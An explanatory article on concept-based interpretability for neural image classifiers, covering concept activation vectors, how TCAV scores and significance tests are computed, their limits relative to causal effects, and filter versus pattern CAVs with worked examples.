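# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: TCAV, concept completeness and causal effect

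## What does it mean to explain a prediction with concepts?

A concept-based explanation describes the output of a neural network in terms of properties that people can name, such as stripes, wheels or eyeglasses. Researchers developed these explanations largely for image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes (zebra, fire engine, golf ball). Such a network computes its answer from pixel values through thousands of intermediate numbers that have no names. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described this difficulty using two vector spaces. The network's state is a point in a space whose axes are pixels and neurons, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts. They defined an interpretation as a function that translates the network's space into the human one, and expected the translation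 to be imperfect and to miss some human concepts altogether.

### A classifier as two functions

A computer stores a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for an image are called the layer's activations for that image. In VGG-16, a standard image network, one late layer produces 25,088 activations, so it represents each photograph as a point in a 25,088-dimensional space. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final step rescales the logits into probabilities.

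To study layer *l* of a network, we can write the network as two functions. The function *f*<sub>l</sub> maps an input *x* to the activations of layer *l*, and the function *h*<sub>l,k</sub> maps those activations to the logit of class *k*. The zebra logit of a photograph *x* is then *h*<sub>l,zebra</sub>(*f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*)). This doesn't change the network, but it separates what the activations retain about the image, which depends on *f*<sub>l</sub>, from what the rest of the network does with them, which depends on *h*<sub>l,k</sub>. Much of the trouble with concept-based explanations comes from confusing the two.

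The other tool is the gradient. Change one pixel by a tiny amount and the score of a class changes a little too. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, give the example of a picture whose cat score slips from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel gives the rate of response:

(*s*(*x* + δ*e*<sub>i</sub>) − *s*(*x*)) / δ

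Here *s* is the score, *e*<sub>i</sub> picks out pixel *i*, and δ is small. The gradient is the list of these rates for all pixels, and a computer can obtain it with one forward and one backward pass through the network. The same calculation works starting from the activations instead of the pixels. The gradient of *h*<sub>l,k</sub> gives the response of the logit to a small shift of the activations in any direction, including directions that involve many neurons.

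A gradient describes only how a logit responds to small changes in a given image. A large change may still lower the logit sharply, even if a small one barely affects it.

### What a saliency map leaves out

Before concept-based explanations, researchers usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps. A basic saliency map shows where in an image the class score is most sensitive, by drawing pixels brighter where the gradient of the score is larger in magnitude.

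Saliency maps do not show which property of the highlighted area mattered. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball. Its dimples and round shape occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the ball is equally compatible with a network that responds to either. A zebra's stripes and outline overlap in much the same way.

A saliency map explains the prediction for a single image. Kim and colleagues give the example of maps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", a user would have to look through many maps and form an impression, because the user can't tell the method in advance to test for ears. With a concept-based method, the user picks a property and a class, and the method returns an answer for the class as a whole. Researchers call this a global explanation,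 while a local explanation concerns a single input. However, a score averaged over hundreds of zebra images may not fit any one of them, and De Santis and colleagues point out that this matters most when an analyst is trying to understand one wrong prediction.

### Concepts as directions

To explain a prediction in terms of stripes, we first have to find stripes among 25,088 unnamed numbers. Kim and colleagues let the user define the concept by example. The user gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through *f*<sub>l</sub>, and compares the resulting points. If the points for the striped pictures lie mostly to one side, an arrow pointing towards that side can represent stripes. This arrow is called a concept activation vector, or CAV. The examples don't have to come from the network's training data, and stripes don't have to be one of its classes.

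Representing a concept as a direction, or arrow, makes two calculations simple. Multiplying an image's activations by the arrow, number by number, and adding up the results gives a single figure for how far the image lies along it. Doing the same with the gradient of the logit gives the logit's response to a small step along the arrow. The calculations are the same whether a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons or confined to one, since a single neuron corresponds to an arrow along one axis. Using directions for concepts had a precedent in some early models that represent words as vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman", as if one arrow stood for gender.

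All of this assumes that the network represents the concept as a direction, which it may not. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, describe something close to this as a common implicit assumption of the field. Its general form is now called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version holds only that some features are directions, and it is almost impossible to refute because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. For example,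 someone can test the claim that stripes are a direction in a given layer of a given network, for a given set of photographs.

A flat boundary may separate striped from plain images even if the direction from plain to striped differs between horses and shirts. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for consistent directions of this sort in 46 networks that turn images into activations. For the change from two to three, they found a consistent direction within every kind of image they tried, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, but it carried over from one kind to another in only 47% of comparisons. Networks trained to match images with text did better than those trained on class labels. The linear assumption is therefore reasonable within one kind of image but doubtful across kinds, and a direction learned from striped fabric may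 be a poor guide to striped animals.

### Where the concepts come from

A person supplied the concept of stripes. An algorithm can also find concepts by searching the activations for recurring patterns, without any labelled examples, and people then look at the results and name them. Yeh and colleagues warn that concepts chosen by people may carry confirmation bias, because an analyst who never thinks of the grass behind the zebra will never test for it. Discovered concepts avoid that problem, but Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that people may not be able to interpret them. The search also often misses the concept the analyst cares about.

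Concept-based methods also differ in when the concepts enter. Most of the methods discussed so far are post hoc, meaning they explain a finished network without changing it. Others build the network around concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes the class from that list. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as independent of whether the concepts are supplied or discovered, so a network built around concepts may use either kind. Much of the appeal of post hoc methods is that they avoid rebuilding a working classifier, which takes a lot of work. Bottleneck models have also traditionally needed a complete list of concepts in advance, and their accuracy often suffers when the list is not expressive enough, according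 to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

### Four claims about stripes and zebras

Suppose an explanation links "stripes" to "zebra". It may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | For stripes and zebras | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Stripes can be read from the activations. | A simple classifier, or probe, that predicts stripes from the activations |
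| Sensitivity | The zebra logit responds to a small step in the stripes direction. | TCAV, short for testing with CAVs |
| Sufficiency | A set of concepts that includes stripes is enough to recover the prediction. | A completeness score |
| Causal effect | Changing the stripes in the image changes the prediction. | The causal concept effect |

A toy network shows why none of these follows from the one above it. Suppose one layer has only two activations. The first, *a*<sub>1</sub>, is 1 if the image contains a horse-shaped body and 0 if not. The second, *a*<sub>2</sub>, is 1 if the image contains stripes and 0 if not. Suppose also that the zebra logit is 3*a*<sub>1</sub>.

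Stripes can be read perfectly from this layer because *a*<sub>2</sub> records them, but the logit does not depend on *a*<sub>2</sub>. A concept can therefore be readable from a layer even when the logit is not sensitive to it. Real networks can also encode information they don't use. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* with crosses and circles in two colours. One classifier sorts them by colour and another by shape. Both may use the same two features with different weights, in which case shape can be learned from the colour classifier's features even though it is irrelevant to that classifier's answers.

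If the logit is instead 3*a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*a*<sub>2</sub>, it rises along the stripes direction for every possible image, so sensitivity holds everywhere. But someone who knew only about the stripes would still be missing nearly everything that determines the score. Adding more concepts to which the logit is sensitive may not fix this. Yeh and colleagues point out that every concept in a set can be salient to a class without the set being sufficient to explain the class's predictions.

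If every horse-shaped body in the available photographs has stripes and nothing else does, the stripes alone are enough to recover every prediction from the earlier logit 3*a*<sub>1</sub>. But painting out the stripes and leaving the body would not change the logit. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives a more natural example. Cars and bicycles often appear together in street scenes, so "car" can look like a reason for the answer "bicycle" even when editing out the cars would leave the classifier's output virtually unchanged.

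Sensitivity also doesn't establish a causal effect. Sensitivity describes how the prediction responds to a small shift in the activations, while a causal effect describes how it responds to a change in the image. There may be no photograph of a real animal that produces the activations reached by a step along the concept direction. Conversely, a network may respond strongly to stripes in the image without representing them as a direction. The causal effect would then be large even though a linear probe would find little.

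Readers easily miss these distinctions because they tend to read every explanation as causal. Bjøru and colleagues, following earlier work on how people explain things to each other, treat ordinary explanations as implicitly causal. If told that a network "found stripes" in a picture it labelled zebra, most people will conclude that it chose the label because of the stripes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, trace many failures in research on language models to the same mistake. A probe measures whether a concept can be decoded, not how the output changes when someone alters the concept, and evidence for an association does not justify a claim about an intervention.

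### Why it matters for a medical model

In medicine, the concept in question is often one that a model should not use. Gichoya and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can detect a patient's race from chest X-rays. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) recovered sex, age group and self-reported race from 1.3 million tissue slides covering 25 organs, with varying success. They caution that when race can be predicted from an image, a clinical model could be using it, which is worth testing, but the prediction alone does not show that the model does.

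A hospital or regulator that confuses the claims can make two mistakes. It may reject a sound model because race can be predicted from its activations, although Glocker and colleagues consider such a model potentially safe if its final layer combines the features in a way unrelated to race. Or it may approve a harmful model because it takes a near-zero result from a test along a single direction to mean that the predictions don't depend on race. The second mistake seems more dangerous to me, because people are less likely to look for a problem that a test has apparently ruled out.

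To learn whether a classifier for "doctor" depends on the person being male, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each male doctor in the photographs with a female doctor in the same clothes and position, and see whether the output changes. Finding a "male" direction in the activations is far easier, but it is evidence that the network represents gender, which the classifier may not use to predict "doctor".

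## How does TCAV measure sensitivity to a concept?

Kim and colleagues published TCAV together with the CAV. TCAV measures whether a class logit goes up or down when the activations move slightly in a concept direction. It requires access to the network's activations and gradients, so an outsider can't apply it to a model that only returns answers.

### From example images to a vector

The analyst starts with the concept images and random images described earlier. The concept set can be small. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect 30 pictures per concept. LIT's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for a tool that analyses language models, gives a rule-of-thumb minimum of 15 examples.

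The analyst records the activations of both sets at a chosen layer *l*. In an image network, a layer usually produces a grid of numbers for each of many channels, and Kim and colleagues flatten all the grids into one list. For example, VGG-16's late layer has 512 channels, each with a 7 by 7 grid, so its list contains 25,088 activations.

The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and answers "striped" if the total is above zero:

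*w* · *a* + *b* > 0

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the classifier sorts as many examples correctly as possible. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary through the activation space, and *w* is the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The CAV, written *v*, is this normal scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the striped side. A step along *v* raises the classifier's total more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

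In a layer with only two activations, *a*<sub>1</sub> might be close to 1 for striped pictures and close to 0 for random ones, while *a*<sub>2</sub> varies in the same way in both sets. The classifier will then put its boundary near *a*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and give *a*<sub>2</sub> no weight, so the CAV for stripes is (1, 0). In real layers, the classifier's weight vector can deviate from the concept's direction, so some later researchers replace this filter CAV with a pattern CAV, the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

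An analyst can check the vector by measuring the classifier's accuracy on held-out images. If the classifier can't tell striped pictures from random ones, the vector means very little. Kim and colleagues used this accuracy as a rough guide to where in a network a concept appears. It was high at every layer for colours, but for objects and people it rose towards the later layers. In *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), the classifiers typically reached 80 to 95% accuracy, and the team worked only with CAVs that reached at least 90%. High accuracy shows only that the concept can be read from the layer's activations.

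Kim and colleagues also checked what their CAVs had captured by sorting pictures according to how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV made from pictures of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes, as on a suit or tie. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a CAV for "model women", the top pictures showed women wearing them. The CAVs had clearly captured something sensible, but a CAV reflects whatever its examples have in common, so one labelled "CEO" covers much besides the job.

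### From a vector to a score

With the CAV in hand, the analyst turns to images of the class, such as zebras. For each image *x*, the conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class logit changes as the activations move along the CAV:

*S*<sub>C,k,l</sub>(*x*) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [*h*<sub>l,k</sub>(*f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*<sub>l,k</sub>(*f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*<sub>l,k</sub>(*f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*)) · *v*

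The subscripts *C*, *k* and *l* stand for the concept, class and layer. The middle expression, called a directional derivative, is the same rate of response as for a single pixel, but with a step of size ε along *v*. In practice, it is calculated by multiplying the gradient ∇*h* by the CAV, as on the right.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

TCAV<sub>C,k,l</sub> = |{*x* ∈ *X*<sub>k</sub> : *S*<sub>C,k,l</sub>(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*<sub>k</sub>|

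*X*<sub>k</sub> is the set of inputs with the label *k*, and the vertical bars count the members of a set.

To see the formulas at work, return to the layer with two activations and the CAV (1, 0). Let the zebra logit be 2*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>. Stripes raise this logit, but less so when *a*<sub>2</sub> is large, as might happen if *a*<sub>2</sub> responded to woven cloth. The gradient has two parts, 2 − *a*<sub>2</sub> for the first activation and −*a*<sub>1</sub> for the second. Multiplying by (1, 0) keeps only the first part, so *S* = 2 − *a*<sub>2</sub>. Four zebra images give these results:

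| Image | *a*<sub>2</sub> | *S* = 2 − *a*<sub>2</sub> | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | no |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The activation for stripes, *a*<sub>1</sub>, does not appear in *S*. A picture with no stripe activation would therefore have the same sensitivity as one with a high stripe activation, provided *a*<sub>2</sub> was the same. Conceptual sensitivity describes how the logit would change with slightly more of the concept, not how much the concept contributed to the prediction.

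### Counting signs and ignoring size

Suppose the fourth image had *a*<sub>2</sub> = 30. Its sensitivity would be −28, and the average over the four images would be strongly negative, but the score would still be 0.75. It would also be 0.75 if the first three sensitivities were only 0.01. The toy network of the previous section had the logit 3*a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*a*<sub>2</sub>, where *a*<sub>1</sub> stood for a horse-shaped body and *a*<sub>2</sub> for stripes. This logit is thirty times as sensitive to the body as to the stripes, but both concepts score 1 because the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity.

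Nicolson and colleagues avoid running TCAV at layers after which the network only computes weighted sums. At such a layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single CAV gets a score of exactly 0 or 1, and averaging over hundreds of images adds no information.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, a paper that Been Kim co-wrote, explain that the sensitivities have no known scale, and that counting only their signs avoids this problem. For example, doubling all the activations of a layer and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them would leave the network's answers unchanged. Every sensitivity at that layer would be half as large, but its sign would stay the same. Comparing the sizes of sensitivities between layers or networks is therefore risky. The objection is much weaker within one layer and one class, and Kim and colleagues noted that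 an analyst could use a measure that takes size into account. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, follows that suggestion and uses the raw sensitivities.

Even the raw sensitivity describes only the effect of a small step along the concept. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high sensitivity is compatible with a prediction that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the activations move along the concept, and also with one that rises from 0.9 to 0.92. When there are several classes, the final probabilities depend on how their logits compare, but the formula uses the logit of only one class. If stripes raise the zebra logit a little and the tiger logit a lot, the TCAV score for zebra can be 1 even though more stripes would make "zebra" less probable.

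Kim and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as neutral. If a CAV *v* is trained on two random sets of images, with one labelled the concept, swapping the labels gives −*v*. This reverses the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. Since the labels are arbitrary, the scores of random CAVs average 0.5 over many draws, if no sensitivity is exactly zero. A score near 1 therefore suggests that the concept's direction raises the logit for nearly all images in the class, and a score near 0 suggests that it lowers the logit for nearly all of them.

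But a network can respond to a concept and still score 0.5. In the two-activation example, take two images with *a*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and two with *a*<sub>2</sub> = 3. The sensitivities are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the score is 0.5, although the logit responds to stripes in every image. A network that ignores the concept can score 0. If the logit is 3*a*<sub>1</sub> and the concept direction is (0, 1), every sensitivity is zero. Because the score counts only positive sensitivities, it is 0, the same as when the concept lowers the logit for every image. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, list this among the score's limitations and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function that gives a sensitivity of zero the value one half. An exact zero is rare in practice, but when a sensitivity is near zero, small errors in the CAV can change its sign, which is one source of the score's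 instability.

### The significance test

A linear classifier will return a vector for any two sets of images, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times. Each run uses the same concept images with a different random set, so it produces a slightly different CAV and a different score. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be fairly consistent across runs and not close to 0.5.

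A two-sided t-test makes this precise. It divides the distance between the average score and 0.5 by the standard error of the average:

*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of runs. If the true average were 0.5, a *t* far from zero in either direction would be unlikely. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when a researcher runs several tests. They divide the permitted error rate α by *m* = 2, so with the usual α of 5%, a concept's *p*-value must be below 0.025.

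With 500 runs, a TCAV score can be statistically significant without being large. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.009, so an average score of 0.53 is more than three standard errors above 0.5. The repeated runs use different random images but the same striped pictures, so even thousands of runs would not show whether a different set of striped pictures would give a different score.

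The paper describes testing against a fixed score of 0.5, but Schrouff and colleagues found that the published code tests against the scores of random CAVs. They followed the code after consulting the original researchers. Nicolson and colleagues also test against random CAVs, which they build from pairs of random sets. They use 30 CAVs per concept, compare the average scores of the concept and random CAVs with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to differ in spread, and require *p* < 0.01. The average for their random CAVs is often very close to 0.5, so the two versions of the test will usually agree. The number of runs varies even more, and *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, recommends at least 10 random sets. Correcting for only two tests also looks lenient when an analyst tries several concepts at many layers. Schrouff and colleagues correct for the number of layers and concepts.

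### Comparing two concepts

An ordinary CAV contrasts a concept, such as stripes, with random images. Sometimes a narrower comparison is more useful, such as brown hair against black hair. Separate CAVs for these two concepts would point in similar directions because both depend on hair. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs for such cases. The analyst trains the classifier to separate examples of concept *C* from examples of concept *D*, without random images, and gets a vector that points from *D* towards *C*. With three textures, the analyst contrasts each with the other two combined, so the relative CAV for stripes separates striped images from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

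The LIT tutorial applies both kinds of CAV to a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It defines the concept "acting" with 28 sentences that contain "acting", "actor" or "actress", and this concept scores about 0.91 for the positive class. The concept "music" does not pass the significance test. For a relative CAV, the tutorial contrasts sentences containing "actor" with copies that use "actress" instead. The result is not significant, so this test provides no evidence that the classifier treats the two words differently.

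The copied sentences isolate the concept well because each pair differs in one word. Pairs of photographs rarely differ in only one feature, but choosing the negative examples carefully can help. If all the striped examples are T-shirts, the tutorial suggests using plain T-shirts as the negative examples, so that the vector represents stripes more and T-shirts less.

A relative score depends on which other concepts are used for comparison. If moving from dots towards stripes raises the zebra logit, stripes may raise it, or dots may only lower it. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, and a bar for "striped" in their charts is best read as "striped rather than dotted or meshed".

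### Stripes, fire engines and aprons

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were classes the networks had learned to predict. They took the concept images from existing datasets and a search engine, and computed CAVs at all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3.

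Many results matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, with 30 pictures per concept, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts. TCAV thus quantified an association that earlier researchers had suspected, because a picture generated to activate a network's dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight.

Other results pointed to bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and race was relevant to the class "ping-pong ball", which Stock and Cisse had earlier found to be associated with one race. The race concept had a stronger signal in layers closer to the output, while texture already influenced the zebra class in earlier layers.

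At one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, which makes little sense, and the significance test removed it. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture.

Nobody knew beforehand how much GoogLeNet relied on stripes or on the sex of the person wearing the apron, so agreement with intuition is weak evidence that the scores are right, particularly as the analysts chose concepts they had reason to expect would matter. The apron result shows that the apron logit tends to rise along a direction learned from pictures of women. We cannot determine from the score whether the network would change its prediction if a man wore the same apron, because that is a causal effect.

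In an appendix, Kim and colleagues describe altering images very slightly so that a network classified them as zebras. They started once from essentially random noise and once from an ordinary photograph of something else. In both cases, the TCAV scores had a different distribution from those of real zebra pictures. The team suggested that unusual scores might help detect manipulated inputs, but acknowledged that this was not yet enough for a defence.

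### The caption experiment

To test TCAV without relying on intuition, Kim and colleagues built a dataset that let them find out what a network relied on. It contained photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. The noise level *p* was the probability that a picture carried a random word, such as "rabbit". At *p* = 0, every cab had the caption "cab". The team trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

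They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. Accuracy should stay high if the network had relied on the pictures and drop if it had relied on the captions, so this test gave an approximate ground truth for which one it used. For TCAV, they made one CAV per class from the pictures and another from the captions. The caption examples kept the word intact but shuffled all the other pixels, so they contained no recognisable cab or cucumber.

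Judging by their accuracy on cab photographs without captions, all four networks relied more on the picture than the caption for this class, whatever the noise level. The TCAV score of the picture concept was also high. For cucumbers, networks trained on noisier captions were more accurate on photographs without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the picture concept.

This is the best evidence in the paper because the ground truth comes from the networks' behaviour on altered inputs, not from their gradients. It shows that TCAV can rank two concepts correctly, and follow a shift from one to the other, when the concepts are easy to tell apart and the researchers can make clean examples of each. However, the ground truth doesn't measure how strongly the caption influences the answer when it is present. High accuracy without captions means that the picture is enough for the right answer,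 but a network that normally used both the picture and the caption could also stay accurate without the caption.

Natural concepts are also harder to isolate. A researcher can cut the word "cab" out of a photograph, but can't so easily find pictures of zebra stripes without anything zebra-like around them. When two concepts appear together in the data, the score for one can reflect the other. The experiment also doesn't establish that the size of a score corresponds to the size of an effect, so it offers little reassurance to an analyst who has a score for only one concept and nothing to rank it against.

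Schrouff and colleagues tested such a case, using a concept irrelevant to the right answer. They trained a small network to predict whether a bar in a noisy image was horizontal or vertical. Each bar was also either red or green, independently of its orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, but its activations still encoded colour well enough to produce a significant CAV. The TCAV scores for colour were significant at two of the three layers, although the sensitivities used to compute them were smaller than those for orientation. The colour's influence also changed sign, from positive at the first two layers to negative at the last.

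TCAV was correct in one sense, because the logit did respond to the colour direction, slightly but consistently. But a significant score doesn't show that a concept is important, though the name "significance test" can lead people to read it that way. Schrouff and colleagues propose a measure that takes the size of the sensitivity into account. It adds up the sensitivity along a path from a neutral starting point, such as a black image, to the real image, then averages the results over the class. The colour was no longer significant under this measure.

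### What people learned from saliency maps

Kim and colleagues used the same captioned photographs to test how well people can judge a network from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used two kinds of saliency map and two networks, one trained with 0% noise and the other with 100%. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and the two kinds of map. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on a ten-point scale, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

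The workers identified the more important concept from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the correct concept, the other kind did not.

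These are poor results for saliency maps, at least for this task. They are less informative about TCAV, because the workers rated only saliency maps. The study compared people's reading of a picture with a number that the researchers computed themselves. Users could also misread a TCAV score, for example by taking a score of 0.9 for "caption" to mean that the caption accounts for 90% of the decision.

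### A model for diabetic eye disease

The last experiment used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness if untreated. The model takes a photograph of the back of the eye and predicts a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from earlier laser treatment, and different signs matter at different levels. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

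The scores agreed with medical practice at level 4, where they were high for the signs doctors associate with that level and low for one that has no diagnostic value there. At level 1, the mild form, they agreed only partly. Microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, another type of lesion that is more typical of level 2. The model also often misgraded level 1 eyes as level 2.

The two observations fit together, and the doctor responded that she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1. Her response shows how an expert who knows nothing about gradients can react to an explanation in her own vocabulary. The high score means that, for most level 1 images, a small step along the HMA direction raises the logit for level 1, but the model's error is to predict level 2, so the score alone does not explain the error. Explaining it would require comparing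 the effect of that step on both logits, or changing the lesions in the images and checking whether the predicted grade changes. Kim and colleagues suggest only that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix such errors.

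## Does the vector capture the concept, and is the score stable?

Every TCAV score depends on a vector estimated from example images, often only a few dozen. The estimation method may be biased towards the wrong direction, which more images won't correct. The vector also changes with the sample of images, and the score can change with it. Both are measurement problems, and they matter even when an analyst asks only whether a logit is sensitive to stripes and makes no causal claim.

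### A good detector can point the wrong way

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that the classifier weights that define a filter CAV are good for detecting a concept but poor for finding its direction. Suppose one activation rises with both stripes and the brightness of the photograph, while a second rises only with brightness. The classifier detects stripes best by subtracting the second activation from the first, so it gives the second a negative weight. The CAV then points towards more stripes and less brightness, even though striped pictures are no darker than others.

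Brightness is a distractor here, meaning something that affects the activations but is unrelated to the concept. To see how the two kinds of CAV treat distractors, write *a*<sub>i</sub> for the activations of image *i*, and let the label *t*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if not. One common way to compute a filter CAV is ridge regression, which looks for the weights *h* and constant *b* that minimise

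Σ<sub>i</sub> (*t*<sub>i</sub> − *h* · *a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*)² + λ‖*h*‖²

The last term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This regression predicts the label from the activations. A pattern CAV reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the label, by minimising

Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖*a*<sub>i</sub> − *t*<sub>i</sub>*h* − *b*‖²

Here *b* is a list of constants, one per activation. Each activation gets its own regression on the label, so the fit can no longer use the brightness activation to correct the mixed one. The solution is the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no concept, this equals the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

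Pahde and colleagues worked out the size of the error for simulated points with only two activations. The concept adds 1 to the first activation and nothing to the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). Each activation also has independent noise with variance σ². The distractor then shifts every point by a random amount along a line at angle τ to the second axis, whether or not the point has the concept. All weight vectors of the form (1, *w*<sub>2</sub>) put the same distance between the averages of the two groups, so the classifier does best with the one that leaves the least scatter around those averages:

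*w*<sub>2</sub> = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

With τ at 45 degrees and σ² at 0.1, *w*<sub>2</sub> is about −0.83, and the filter CAV points 40 degrees away from the concept. More data would not reduce this error, because the tilted vector is the better detector. The pattern CAV approaches (1, 0) as the sample grows, because the distractor has the same average in both groups and cancels out of the difference between their means. This holds only if the distractor is unrelated to the concept in the example images, which is not true of confounded examples.

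The tilt can make a classifier appear sensitive to a concept when it isn't. In another simulation, the team chose a classifier whose output did not change along the true concept direction. The sensitivity computed from the pattern CAV stayed at zero for every angle of the distractor, while the sensitivity computed from the filter CAV varied with the angle.

Filter CAVs also depend on the scale of the activations. If one activation is multiplied by 1,000, the concept's effect on it becomes 1,000 times as large, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling all activations to a common range before training reduces this problem, but analysts often skip this step.

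### Testing the vectors against a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of "striped" in a real network, so Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into the images themselves. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of the Pediatric Bone Age dataset. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, to build ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a particular wing or beak, with the other parts chosen at random.

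This let them produce each image with and without the concept. They took the difference between the two sets of activations as the true direction and compared it with the CAVs by cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In VGG16, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. Filter CAVs separated the examples better, as expected. Rescaling the activations improved the filter CAVs, but the pattern CAVs were still closer to the true direction.

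The comparison somewhat favours pattern CAVs, since the "true" direction is itself a difference in activations. But that is the right standard for a sensitivity test, which measures how the logit responds when the activations change as they would if the concept were added. Pahde and colleagues recommend filter CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

The FunnyBirds networks had to use each class's defining part, so TCAV should return a score far from 0.5. With pattern CAVs, the average distance from 0.5 was the maximum possible for all three networks tested. With filter CAVs, it was below the maximum on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and for some wings the noise in the vector turned the sensitivity negative. On ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached the maximum. However, this measure doesn't distinguish a score of 1 from a score of 0, so a vector with the wrong sign for every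 image would also reach the maximum.

A more practical test retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV, so that they would stop relying on the inserted feature. In VGG16, timestamps initially accounted for 62% of the relevance, a measure of how much each part of an image contributes to the output. The penalty reduced this to 26% with a pattern CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with filter CAVs. In ResNet18, the pattern CAV raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, while the best filter CAV reached 60%. However, the pattern CAV also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

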